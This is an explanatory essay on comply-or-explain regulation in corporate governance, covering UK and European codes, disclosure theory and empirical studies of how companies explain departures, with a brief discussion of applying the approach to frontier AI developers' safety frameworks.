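# Comply-or-explain rules: the corporate governance evidence and their use for frontier AI developers

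## What comply-or-explain is and how it differs from disclosure and mandates

Comply-or-explain is a form of regulation in which an organisation must either follow the recommendations, called provisions, in a published code or state which ones it does not follow and why. A declared decision not to follow a provision is called a departure. Comply-or-explain began in 1992 in British corporate governance, which concerns how boards direct companies and answer to shareholders, and regulators across Europe and beyond have since adopted it. Versions of the rule now also apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

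Softcat, a listed British supplier of IT infrastructure, is a recent example of comply-or-explain. On 29 June 2026 its board announced in *Extension of Chairman's tenure* that Graeme Watt would stay on as non-executive chair for up to another four years, until April 2030. Watt was chief executive from April 2018 to July 2023 and became chair the following month. Under Provision 19 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, a chair should leave within nine years of first joining the board, in any role. Watt reaches nine years in April 2027, so the board plans to exceed the limit by up to three years.

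No regulator has to approve the board's decision to keep Watt, but the board must report it. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which writes the Code, lists the reporting requirements in *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021). A listed company's annual report must state whether the company complied with every relevant provision throughout the year. If it did not, the report must identify the provisions it did not comply with, give the company's reasons and, for any provision that applies continuously, give the period of non-compliance. Softcat's annual report for the year that includes April 2027 will therefore have to name Provision 19, give the period of non-compliance and explain why the board kept Watt, as will each later report until Watt leaves.

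The board has probably already given most of its explanation in the June announcement. The directors unanimously judged the extension to be in shareholders' interests, citing Watt's experience of the sector and the independent challenge Watt brings as chair. They consulted shareholders first, and shareholders will still vote on Watt's re-election every year. Watt's appointment as chair was an earlier departure, because Provision 9 advises against a chief executive becoming chair of the same company.

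Other boards give shorter explanations and promise to stop departing from the Code sooner. Uniphar, an Irish healthcare company, has adopted the UK Code. In its *Corporate Governance Statement*, the board names Provision 19, acknowledges that its chair has passed the nine-year limit, and cites a succession plan, approved in 2023, under which the chair leaves at the 2026 annual meeting.

In its 2021 guidance, the FRC reported finding companies that had kept a chair past nine years without acknowledging any departure, including one whose chair had sat on the board for more than 20 years. Companies could keep a chair that long if they explained why, and this is the core of comply-or-explain.

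The FRC softened the nine-year limit before it took effect. According to Board Agenda (2018), a draft of the 2018 Code appeared to impose a flat limit, which would have affected many sitting chairs, 19 of them in the FTSE 100. The FRC then added a clause allowing an extension "for a limited time", with a clear explanation, particularly for chairs who had previously been non-executive directors. (Watt had been an executive.) Even a justified extension still counts as a departure from the Code, and the FRC's 2021 guidance tells companies to report and explain it as one. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reports that 39 of 100 sampled companies had departed from at least one provision, and that chair tenure was among the most frequent departures.

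### The Cadbury Report and the machinery it left behind

Comply-or-explain comes from a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury, which the FRC, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up in 1991. A run of company failures had shaken confidence in British boards and auditors. The Cadbury Report, published in December 1992, responded with a short code of best practice and asked listed companies to state whether they followed it and give reasons where they did not. In the FRC's *Comply or Explain* (2012), a volume of essays for the Code's twentieth anniversary, the American lawyer Ira Millstein wrote that he knew of no earlier example of the policy and traced it to Cadbury's conviction that no single prescription suits all times and places.

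The machinery has three parts, and different people operate each of them.

The Code is not legislation. The FRC revises it without going to Parliament, and a company that ignores a provision commits no offence; Mondaq's *Corporate law update* (2026) calls compliance "technically voluntary". This lets the FRC recommend things that a legislature might hesitate to impose. Sarah Hogg, who chaired the FRC in 2012, gave the example of annual elections for all directors, which the FRC had introduced a couple of years earlier and companies had widely adopted. Hogg also recalled that in 1992 many companies still had one person as both chair and chief executive, and she credited the Code with making this highly unusual twenty years later. As chair of the body that publishes the Code, she was not a neutral witness, and the change alone does not show how much the Code contributed to it.

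Reporting against the Code is a legal duty. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, makes the Listing Rules under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, according to the preamble to the FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026). Commercial companies and closed-ended investment funds, the two listing categories that the Code covers, cannot opt out of reporting, wherever they are incorporated. The binding rule is quite narrow, since it governs what the annual report contains and leaves the board to decide how the company acts.

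In corporate governance, shareholders and the firms that advise them how to vote then judge the explanation. Neither the FRC nor the FCA rules on whether Softcat's reasons for keeping Watt are good enough. In the introduction to its *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), the FRC gives investors "every right to challenge explanations if they are unconvincing" and asks them not to judge explanations mechanically. But it cannot make them read carefully, and by its own account many do not. The FRC (2026) conceded in March that companies, investors and advisers have come to view departures with suspicion, so some companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better.

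### Principles and provisions

The UK Code consists of lettered principles and numbered provisions. The principles are general statements of good governance, and a listed company must apply them and describe how. The provisions are specific, and a company may depart from any of them. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) calls the regime for principles "apply and explain", to distinguish it from comply-or-explain.

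Softcat's case shows how the principles and provisions fit together. Principle F calls for a chair to show objective judgement throughout their tenure, and Principle K calls for boards to consider length of service and refresh their membership regularly. Provision 19 sets a numerical limit on the chair's tenure. Softcat's board may depart from that limit, but it still has to show how it applies Principles F and K with a chair in their twelfth year on the board. For chairs who were not independent when appointed, the FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) says a good explanation should cover why a new independent chair might not do as well, with the same two principles in mind.

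Companies must apply the Code's principles, but they can hardly fail to do so, since the FRC describes them as simple enough for every company to apply. The provisions are precise enough for an outsider to check, but they are optional. Almost all of the Code's effect therefore comes from comparing what a company does with a specific provision, so the wording of the provisions matters a great deal.

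That wording sometimes changes what counts as compliance. Under Provision 5, a board should engage with its workforce through a director appointed from the workforce, a formal advisory panel or a designated non-executive director. According to the FRC's 2021 guidance, a board that uses none of these methods still complies if it explains its alternative and why it considers it effective. Provisions 25 and 26, which refer to the FRC's separate standard on audit committees, work similarly. A committee complies if it follows only the points relevant to its company and reports which ones it left out, but a committee that ignores the standard must declare two departures. Counts of compliance therefore depend partly on how much flexibility the drafters built into each provision.

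### The spread abroad, and the variants

Marco Becht, a professor of corporate governance in Brussels, wrote in the FRC's anniversary volume that every EU member state and more than 60 other countries had copied or adapted the Cadbury Code by 2012, with the United States the notable exception. A database of governance codes held over 350 documents by then. Some of the recommendations suited other countries poorly, because Cadbury had written for companies with a single board and dispersed institutional shareholders. Many continental companies had controlling families, and in the largest German companies employees choose half of the supervisory board. Many companies still appointed independent directors when a code recommended it, and Becht wrote that peer pressure and the threat of regulation produced high levels of compliance even among reluctant companies.

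Germany puts its comply-or-explain rule in statute. A government-appointed commission writes the German Corporate Governance Code, and section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act requires the boards of listed companies to declare each year which of its recommendations they have not followed. When the duty began in 2002, companies only had to list their departures. They did not have to give reasons until 2009, so for seven years the German rule was, in effect, comply-or-disclose.

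The drafters of the Netherlands' 2003 Tabaksblat Code chose the phrase "apply or explain", as did South Africa's King III code of 2009. Becht explains that "comply" made a departure sound like a failing, and the drafters wanted companies to be able to deviate without shame. Becht thought the effect of the wording debatable.

EU company law followed in 2006 with Directive 2006/46/EC, which requires companies listed on a regulated market to publish a corporate governance statement that identifies the code they are subject to, or have chosen, and explains any departure from it. The directive was meant partly to help companies incorporated in one country and listed in another, which could face two incompatible codes. Becht considered the result a "disclosure monster". A large company with unusual governance might publish over a hundred pages of explanation, while a company that followed all of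 the code, or none of it, could publish one sentence. Becht proposed dropping "comply" and keeping "explain", with instructions on what every company must describe. This would have turned comply-or-explain back into disclosure, though more demanding than most.

"If not, why not" is the Australian name for what is in substance comply-or-explain. It has been used for the recommendations of the ASX Corporate Governance Council since 2003, and a board may reject a recommendation as unsuitable if it gives its reasons. "Apply and explain", by contrast, removes the option to depart. Every organisation is expected to describe how it has met a broad principle, even if it has nothing unusual to report. An organisation therefore cannot simply declare full compliance, but readers have no specific provision to check its report against. The UK uses this approach for the Code's principles and, as Mondaq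 notes, for the Wates Principles, a governance code for large private companies.

### From plain disclosure to mandates

Comply-or-explain falls between disclosure rules and mandates. These regimes differ in who sets the standard and which failures have legal consequences.

| Regime | Who sets the standard of conduct | What brings a legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain disclosure | Nobody | Failing to publish |
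| Own policy with a penalty | The organisation itself | Failing to publish, or breaking the published policy |
| Comply-or-explain | The authors of an outside code | Failing to report a departure or the reasons for it |
| Comply or prove an equivalent | The legislature, with an outside code as the default way to comply | Breaching the legal duty, with the code as evidence |
| Mandate | The legislature or a regulator | Any breach |

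Plain disclosure can require very little. Under section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015, larger businesses must publish an annual statement of the steps they have taken to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. A business can also comply by stating that it has taken no steps, though this might embarrass it.

Under California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, a website operator can be penalized for breaking its own privacy policy. Operators of commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information must post a policy, and they break the law if they knowingly, or negligently and materially, fail to follow it. The statute specifies topics the policy must cover but lets the operator decide how much protection to promise. The main objection to such rules is that they enforce consistency but can reward modest promises, because an operator that promises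 less has fewer commitments it could break.

Comply-or-explain removes that escape because someone other than the company writes the benchmark. But the California law can penalise conduct, though only conduct that contradicts a company's promises, whereas the Listing Rules never penalise a company for keeping its chair too long. The regimes therefore can't be ranked on a simple scale of strictness. A company that faces a penalty for breaking its own ambitious policy may be more tightly bound than one that reports against a code.

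British health and safety law goes a step further with its approved codes of practice. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and the regulations under it impose broad duties on employers, and the Health and Safety Executive approves codes that give practical guidance on meeting them, such as one on controlling legionella bacteria in water systems. Under section 17 of the Act, disregarding a code is not in itself an offence. But if an employer is prosecuted and shown to have failed to observe a relevant provision, the court must treat the matter to which it relates as proved, unless it is satisfied that the employer met the legal duty in some other way.

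The employer, like Softcat's board, is free to do something different. Softcat's board has to state its reasons, but no official has to accept them. An employer who departs from the legionella code has to convince a criminal court that the alternative worked, probably after someone has fallen ill. The employer also has a legal duty that applies whether or not they follow the approved code, whereas no legal duty underlies Provision 19.

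Under a mandate, a company cannot explain instead of complying. For example, a UK public company must file its accounts within six months of its year-end, even if it can explain why a different deadline would suit its circumstances better. Late filing brings a civil penalty that grows with the delay.

A subject can move from one regime to another. British ministers planned to require boards by law to make a formal statement about their internal controls, but they have since abandoned the bill. According to Mondaq, Provision 29 of the 2024 Code has effectively replaced that plan. For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, boards report on their controls under the Code, and a board that does not want to make the declaration can depart from the provision and explain why. Wright (2026), in *FCA moves to ‘comply or explain’ approach for UK sustainability reporting*, reported that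 the FCA had decided in September 2026 to put listed companies' sustainability reporting on a comply-or-explain basis, under rules that take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Accountability, answerability and sanction

Supporters of comply-or-explain usually say that it makes companies accountable, but whether it does depends on what "accountable" means. The most widely used definition in public administration research comes from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, who described accountability in a 2007 *European Law Journal* article as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as bad publicity.

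In Softcat's case, the actor is the board and the forum is the shareholders. The account is the announcement and the later annual reports. Shareholders could ask questions during the consultation and can ask more at annual meetings. They pass judgement when they vote on Watt's re-election, and the possible consequence is that Watt loses the chair.

Under comply-or-explain, the Listing Rules require a company to give a statement with reasons, but they don't give shareholders the power to remove directors. That power comes from company law, which requires only a simple majority of votes, and it doesn't depend on a governance code. Annual re-election strengthens the power, but it is itself a code provision (number 18) from which a board could depart. When people credit comply-or-explain with holding boards to account, they are describing the combined effect of a duty to explain and voting rights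 that shareholders already had.

Answerability is the duty to give an account and face questions about it, while sanction is the power to punish or stop the actor. A company can face either without the other. Under Provision 4, if 20 per cent or more of the votes go against a board's recommendation, the company should explain how it will consult shareholders about their reasons, publish an update within six months and say in the next annual report what difference the feedback made. The board faces no sanction and may well have won the vote, but it has to answer the minority in public. Conversely, a company can pay an automatic late-filing penalty without anyone asking why the accounts were late.

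Most leading frontier AI developers already publish a safety framework, a policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models, but each developer chooses what goes into its own. An outside code lets outsiders compare what a developer does with what somebody else recommended, and ask for the reasons behind any gap. One such code is the EU Code of Practice of July 2025. A developer may sign it to show that it meets the EU's AI Act, or stay out and show the same thing by other means. Whether a duty to explain departures makes developers more accountable than disclosure alone depends a good deal on who reads the explanations. Softcat's explanation goes to shareholders, who can vote Watt out. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm hold no shares in the company that trained it, and it is not obvious who would read a developer's explanation with both the knowledge to question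 it and the power to act on a bad one.

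## Why a duty to explain might do more than disclosure, in theory

Supporters of comply-or-explain claim four effects for it. A published code gives readers a list to check a company against, so they can see what it has left out. A board that must report on every provision has to decide whether to follow each one. Once the board publishes its reasons, shareholders can check them and quote them back to the directors in later years. Finally, a company can depart from a provision that does not suit it. This last effect is an advantage over a mandate, not over plain disclosure, which has no rule to depart from. The case for comply-or-explain over disclosure therefore depends on the other three, and there is a respectable economic argument that disclosure should work without such help.

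### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells apples in boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, that the seller has counted them, and that the seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the label gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by printing "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers should read "at least six" as exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and prints the true number, even without competitors.

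Among several sellers, the best one discloses its quality to stand apart from the rest. Buyers would then group the second best with worse sellers, so it discloses too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this literature, describes this process, usually called "unraveling". If unraveling happened everywhere, a law against lying would be enough, and a law requiring disclosure would waste money.

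Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman holds back is unfavourable, so the salesman reports everything. Milgrom also explained that the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Grossman's buyers can in effect do this, because they know that every box contains some number of apples. Readers of an annual report usually cannot. If a company never mentions how long its chair has served, the board may be hiding a long tenure, may have nothing to hide, or may never have thought about it. Shareholders therefore cannot reasonably assume the worst about every subject a report leaves out.

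Disclosure also reveals less when its audience has limited attention. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, say ten out of fifty, and the salesman reports the ten most favourable. The buyer can infer that the other forty are no better than the worst of the ten, but not how much worse they are. A company that picks the topics of its own governance report can similarly choose the most favourable ones.

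Dranove and Jin list other ways for unravelling to fail. Disclosure may cost money, the standard may be unclear, and readers may misunderstand what they see or draw naive conclusions from what they don't see. Restaurants, for example, did not usually publish their hygiene reports until regulators made them. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory game in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they got repeated feedback. Shareholders get a report only once a year and seldom learn what was missing from it, so their feedback is probably worse than the players' was.

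Readers also can't count on rival companies or critics to fill the gaps. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition among informants is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or knows too little about the relevant variables. A sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need the competition.

### What a benchmark adds

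A code gives readers some of the knowledge that Milgrom's buyer needs, because someone other than the company has chosen the questions and published the expected answers. A listed British company that does not report Provision 19 among its departures has in effect claimed to comply with the nine-year limit, and anyone can check that claim against the date the chair joined the board.

Codes can also cover information that a company has not yet gathered. Dranove and Jin note that mandatory disclosure can backfire, because sellers who must publish whatever they find may choose to find out less. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. A code can include a recommendation to run the study, and a company that doesn't run it must then explain why.

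An example with invented numbers shows how much visibility could matter. Suppose departing from a provision saves a company 10 but costs it 40 if a reader notices and acts, perhaps by voting against a director. The chance that a reader notices is 0.2 under plain disclosure and 0.9 under comply-or-explain. The expected cost of departing is that chance, times the chance that a reader who notices then acts, times 40.

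| Regime | Chance that a reader notices | Expected cost if the reader acts half the time | Expected cost if the reader acts one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain disclosure | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.8 |
| Comply-or-explain | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 18 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.6 |

If readers act half the time, the company departs from the provision under plain disclosure, because departing saves it 10 and has an expected loss of 4. Under comply-or-explain, the expected loss from departing is 18, so the company follows the provision. If readers act only one time in ten, the company departs under both regimes.

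Under plain disclosure, the company would lose only 8 on average even if readers acted every time, so shareholders could not deter it. Under comply-or-explain, they deter it once readers act more often than the break-even rate of about 28 per cent (10 divided by 36). Below that rate, better visibility has no effect.

### Making the board decide

The 2006 edition of the UK code instructed every company to review each provision carefully and give "a considered explanation" for any departure (quoted in Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009, *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'*). A board that has let its chair stay on out of habit then has to discuss the decision, because somebody must draft the explanation. A duty only to disclose the departure may never prompt that discussion.

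Some of the better evidence for this effect comes from a critic, David Mayhew, then vice chair at J.P. Morgan. He complained in the FRC's anniversary essays that companies had spent weeks, and possibly years, considering whether their plans were robust enough to justify a visible departure from the Code. He wrote that non-executive directors complained more about the time they lost to the Code than about anything else. Mayhew considered that time wasted, but it suggests that the duty makes boards deliberate. By his account, though, directors were weighing how a departure would look as well as whether it was wise.

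### Reasons as evidence

A reader who knows that a company departed from a rule still has to judge whether it had a good reason. A written explanation helps only if companies with good reasons write different explanations from companies with bad reasons. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an explanation should change the reader's judgment.

These numbers are again only illustrative. Suppose there are 100 departures, of which 50 have good reasons and 50 do not. Companies with good reasons give a specific explanation 80 per cent of the time, which makes 40 specific explanations. If the other companies imitate them equally often, they produce another 40. A specific explanation then has a 40 in 80 chance of coming from a company with good reasons, which is the same 50 per cent chance the reader would have assumed before reading it. Milgrom calls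 such a signal, which is equally likely whatever the truth, "neutral".

Now suppose that only 20 per cent of the companies with bad reasons can manage a convincing imitation. They produce ten specific explanations, and the reader's confidence in a specific explanation rises to 40 out of 50:

P(good reason | specific) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Vague explanations also become informative. Only ten of the 50 departures without a specific explanation have good reasons, so a reader who sees boilerplate (wording that would fit any company) can estimate a 20 per cent chance that the departure has a good reason.

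The value of an explanation therefore depends on how hard it is to fake. Grossman contrasted a diamond seller, who can state a weight that anyone can check, with a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. Softcat's explanation for keeping its chair contains both kinds of statement. Outsiders can check that shareholders vote on Watt every year and that the extension ends by April 2030. They will find it much harder to check how much independent challenge Watt provides.

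Grossman argued that when buyers can't easily verify a product's quality, the seller can guarantee something they will be able to observe. Few buyers can judge how well a car was built, for example, so the manufacturer offers a warranty against breakdown. A dated promise in an explanation works a little like a warranty. When Uniphar's board wrote that its chair would leave at the 2026 annual meeting, it gave shareholders something they could easily check afterwards. Shareholders get no refund if the board breaks the promise, but they can raise it at the next election of directors.

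### Letting companies out of a bad rule

Drafters cannot foresee every company's circumstances. Seidl and colleagues explain that under comply-or-explain, drafters need not try, because each company assesses for itself whether a provision fits, and the code stays short. According to Luo and Salterio (2014), in *Governance Quality in a "Comply or Explain" Governance Disclosure Regime*, economic theories of the firm predict that companies will use this freedom to adopt the practices that suit them best and add the most value. Arcot, Bruno and Faure Grimaud (2005) summarise the wider hope that companies will follow the spirit of a code, whereas a statute would have them ticking boxes and leave no room for sound deviations.

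Letting companies depart from a code may also let its drafters set higher standards. Vanessa Knapp, a lawyer at Freshfields, argued in the FRC's essays that a statutory code with penalties would have come under much greater pressure to set standards that most companies could meet on the first day. Knapp wrote that companies often resisted a new provision at first, but most came round to it. Anthony Hilton, a financial columnist, argued in the same volume that opponents could go their own way for a while, so the rest could move on without anyone having to defeat them first. If Knapp and Hilton are right, a code that companies may depart from can change more companies than a law would, because the law would have set lower standards.

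### Three objections

The most familiar objection is boilerplate, and the Bayes example shows why it matters. Published explanations are public, so a company with a bad reason can copy phrasing that worked for another, and such imitation may well become more common over time. Seidl and colleagues, sorting the explanations of large British and German companies, needed a category for "empty justification". If most explanations fell into that category, readers would know of more departures but have no better idea which ones to worry about.

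Companies can also claim to comply when they do not, as those with undeclared long-serving chairs in effect did. Grossman and Milgrom assume that nobody lies, and comply-or-explain relies on the same assumption. Suppose, in the first illustration, that a false claim of compliance brings the chance of detection back down to 0.2. The expected cost of departing then falls from 18 to 4, so the benchmark has achieved nothing. If readers act half the time, a company caught lying would have to lose more than 100, rather than 40, to restore the deterrent. Reports against a code therefore depend on whatever penalties and reputational damage follow false statements, which the code itself does not supply.

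The last objection is that some companies comply when they should not. Mayhew called the choice between complying and explaining "Hobson's Choice", because the stigma of explaining pushes boards to comply. Hilton thought that investors lost patience with departures after two or three annual reports, and that boards then complied to avoid a lower share price. Marco Becht, in the same collection, warned that embarrassing companies into conformity threatened the diversity of their governance.

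If readers cannot tell good reasons from bad and act on half of all departures, every company that departs expects to lose 18, even if the provision suits it poorly. A company that would gain 10 from a sensible departure will therefore comply, as will companies with no good reason to depart. Now suppose that readers act on only one in ten of the departures that come with a specific explanation they believe. The company with a good reason expects to lose 3.6 and departs, while a company that can offer only boilerplate still expects to lose 18. A duty to explain can therefore deter unjustified departures and still allow sensible ones, but only if the explanations are informative.

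Compliance for show can also do harm. Dranove and Jin report that hospital report cards can encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improves the hospitals' scores but harms the people the scores were meant to help. They also cite theoretical work in which sellers improve the aspect of quality they must disclose and cut back on the others. Similarly, a board can appoint directors who meet a code's test of independence but never ask difficult questions.

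### The conditions the theory needs

The case for a duty to explain depends on a sound code, an attentive audience with the power to act, and reasons that somebody can check.

A code is sound for this purpose if most companies would do well to follow it and most departures from it deserve a question. Becht doubted that anyone could write a meaningful best-practice standard across different companies and markets. If nine in ten departures had good reasons, and the other figures in the Bayes example stayed the same, about 69 per cent of departures with boilerplate explanations would still be justified. Readers who punished boilerplate would then mostly be punishing companies that had good reasons but explained them badly.

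For a duty to explain to work, its audience has to read the explanations, understand them and be able to act on them. Seidl and colleagues describe the intended mechanism, "somewhat simplistically" by their own account, as investors marking down the shares of companies whose departures they find unjustified. Investors would have to read a great deal to do this. Michelle Edkins of BlackRock, the asset manager, wrote in 2012 that it had a team of 20 people covering governance at 12,000 companies, or 600 companies each. Much of BlackRock's money tracked an index, and for that money it could not sell a company's shares because of a poor explanation. Its starting point was to support management, and it raised its concerns in private. Private pressure can still have consequences for a board, but a board that expects a supportive reader is closer to the one-in-ten column of the table than to the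 other. Roger Carr, then the chair of Centrica, said that compliance and explanation work only if owners apply judgement and challenge.

Drafters of a comply-or-explain rule can make reasons easier to check by asking companies to state their alternative arrangement, the period of the departure and the date it will end. Outsiders can compare these details with later events. Drafters can do little about reasons that depend on facts only the company knows. For those, readers need an auditor or an official with access to the facts, or they have to trust the company.

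## What companies write when they depart from a code

Since the mid-2000s, researchers in several countries have read annual reports to study the reasons companies give for departing from a code. They use content analysis, which means sorting passages of text into categories under fixed rules and counting how many fall into each. Most check whether a company gave a reason tied to its own circumstances or one that any company could have given. The share of explanations that met the researchers' standard ranges from about a fifth in one British study to almost three quarters in a Swedish one, partly because some researchers graded more strictly than others.

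### Grading an explanation

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London. They read 1,286 annual reports covering December 1998 to June 2004 and checked each one against eight provisions of the British code then in force, such as having different people as chair and chief executive and limiting directors' notice periods to a year or less. Companies complied in 84.7 per cent of the 10,288 cases and departed from the code in the other 1,576.

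Arcot and colleagues sorted the departures into those with no explanation, a general explanation or a specific one. A specific explanation had to contain details of the company's own circumstances that an outsider could verify. BBA gave one in its 1998 report for not naming a senior independent director, the non-executive to whom others can take concerns about the chair. It said that three new non-executives had joined within the past year and the board wanted time to settle. Reuters made the same departure in 1999 and gave only a general explanation, that its board considered the appointment "unnecessary at present".

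Companies gave no reason for 17 per cent of their departures, although the code required one. About six in ten departures had a general explanation and about two in ten had a specific one. More than 40 per cent of the departures on senior independent directors had a specific explanation, against 14 per cent of those on nomination committees. Companies without a senior independent director also gave more varied reasons, such as the risk of dividing the board. Many companies whose remuneration committee membership departed from the code simply asserted that complying would not be in their interest.

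Here is how the grading works on two invented explanations of the same departure. A FTSE 250 company (one of the 250 that rank below the FTSE 100) has two independent directors on its audit committee, and Provision 24 of the UK Code recommends at least three for a company of that size. The boilerplate version is:

> The audit committee has two members. The board considers that this arrangement suits the company's needs and is in the best interests of shareholders.

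The specific version is:

> We did not comply with Provision 24 from 3 March to the year end, because our audit committee had two independent members instead of three. Priya Shah resigned from the board on 3 March to join one of our suppliers. Our only independent director outside the committee joined in February and has no audit experience, so we decided to recruit a new member. A committee of two may challenge management less, so the external auditor has attended every meeting since March. We expect to appoint a third member by 30 September.

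Arcot and colleagues would grade the boilerplate version as general, because the only fact it gives is the size of the committee, which is the departure it is supposed to explain. They would grade the other version as specific, because an outsider can look up the date of Shah's resignation and the background of the director who joined in February, and can check in October whether the committee has a third member.

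Neither grade depends on whether the explanation is true. If Shah really resigned because the chief executive kept refusing to answer questions about the accounts, the specific version would earn the same grade and would probably mislead more people than the boilerplate. Arcot and Bruno checked the facts in companies' explanations where they could and found some that were inaccurate, but motives are harder to check than facts such as dates. Arcot and colleagues did not judge whether the reasons made business sense, so they called their own count of good explanations optimistic.

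The share of specific explanations rose after early 2001, perhaps because the Enron and WorldCom scandals drew attention to governance. The average improved because companies with poor explanations switched to full compliance sooner, not because individual companies got better at explaining. Most kept the same type of explanation until they switched. Only one company in the sample stopped following a provision and gave a specific reason other than a temporary difficulty such as a chief executive's resignation. There should have been many more if boards were using the code's flexibility to adjust their governance as circumstances changed. Arcot and colleagues suspected that shareholders were pressing for compliance and paying little attention to the reasons.

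### Kinds of justification in Britain and Germany

Seidl and colleagues studied statements published in 2006 by 257 of the largest listed companies in the UK and Germany, which declared 708 departures. Two of the researchers separately read 50 passages declaring departures and drew up categories from them. They then compared their categories, tested the agreed list on another 100 passages and worked through the rest. More than half of the British companies declared full compliance, against 14 per cent of the German ones. The average German company declared 4.4 departures and the average British company about one.

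The table groups their 20 or so types of explanation into six categories. The percentages are shares of all explanations in each country, and the British column adds up to slightly over 100 because of rounding.

| What the company wrote about the departure | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Declared it and added nothing | 15% | 39% |
| Described an alternative but gave no reason | 17% | 8% |
| Gave an "empty" justification | 9% | 9% |
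| Objected to the provision itself | 7% | 19% |
| Gave a reason tied to its own situation | 52% | 22% |
| Other, or unclear | 1% | 3% |

An empty justification looks like a reason but contains none. CeWe Color, a German photo-finishing company, explained one departure by saying it would keep to its existing practice, which only restates the departure. The top three rows add up to 41 per cent of the British explanations and 55 per cent of the German ones, none of which gave a real reason. This count may be a little harsh because, as Seidl and colleagues concede, a company that describes its alternative in detail is arguably justifying it. German law also did not yet require reasons in 2006, which may explain the gap between the countries as much as boards' attitudes do.

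Companies that objected to a provision argued that it was a bad rule for all companies. Fresenius, a German healthcare company, wrote that publishing each manager's pay would make it harder to vary pay by performance and responsibility. Such objections were the most common type of explanation among the 30 largest companies in each country, making up over a quarter. This criticism can be useful. British companies persistently refused to keep their chairs off the remuneration committee, and the code's drafters eventually accepted that the chair could be a member.

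The 52 per cent of British explanations tied to the company's situation seem to be what the system intended, but most of them concerned timing. In about 24 per cent of all British explanations, the company cited a temporary problem, such as a director leaving early for health reasons, and in another 13 per cent it had only recently joined the stock exchange. Hardly any companies cited their industry, which some of the experts had expected to be a common reason. Supporters value flexibility because companies differ, but most of these companies wanted the same arrangements as everyone else and needed more time to put them in place.

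### Which companies explain themselves better

In *What determines the informativeness of firms' explanations for deviations*, Hooghiemstra (2012) graded the explanations of listed Dutch companies for 2005 to 2009. The grades were much like those of Arcot and colleagues. The average annual report declared nearly six departures. About 14 per cent had no explanation, 47 per cent had a generic one and 39 per cent had one specific to the company. The number of explanations of each kind did not change significantly over the five years.

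Hooghiemstra also found that companies with large shareholders gave more informative explanations, as did companies followed by more financial analysts. Companies that relied more on debt gave less informative ones. There was some indication that companies with stronger boards explained better, but institutional investors' holdings made no apparent difference. These are only associations, and all the characteristics together accounted for no more than about 17 per cent of the variation in how informative the explanations were.

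Small, scattered shareholders seem to get vaguer explanations than large ones, which is a problem for comply-or-explain because they have little to go on except the annual report. A family that owns 40 per cent of a company can telephone the chair. Drawing on interviews with company insiders, Seidl and colleagues speculated that the relationship might be reversed in Germany, where a dominant family may value its privacy and feel no need to justify anything in public. Hooghiemstra tested ownership directly, so the Dutch result probably deserves more weight, at least for the Netherlands.

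Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, returned to the FTSE 350 with a longer checklist. They compared 438 explanations from 2004/5 with 208 from 2011/12 on seven characteristics:

- the explanation's location in the annual report
- its completeness, which included naming the provision
- its originality, meaning whether the company had copied it
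- its length
- its complexity, meaning how hard it was to read
- its specificity
- its attestation, meaning whether the auditors had raised any concern

Companies got better at the mechanics of explaining between the two periods. The share of companies that gave a full explanation and named the provision alongside it rose from under 40 per cent to around 60 per cent, and the average explanation grew from 74 words to 87. (The specific version above has 91 words, just short of the 100 to 199 that Shrives and Brennan consider best, though they admit that their length bands are somewhat arbitrary.) Nearly all the explanations were still difficult or very difficult to read on the Flesch scale, which is based on the length of words and sentences.

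The share of companies that gave no specific explanation rose from 55 per cent in 2004/5 to 60 per cent in 2011/12. FTSE 250 companies accounted for the increase, while FTSE 100 companies roughly held steady. Shrives and Brennan suggest that the largest companies take more care because more people are watching them, which fits Hooghiemstra's finding about analysts.

Shrives and Brennan tested whether companies copy each other's explanations by running those of 32 companies, each with the same person as chair and chief executive, through the plagiarism checker Turnitin. More than a third of the explanations matched student essays, presumably because the students had quoted them. Twelve partly matched other companies' explanations, but the shared words came from the code itself. This is some evidence that companies don't copy each other, though it covers only one provision and a small group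 of companies. Boards may write similar explanations without copying, since there are only so many ways to say that an arrangement suits the company.

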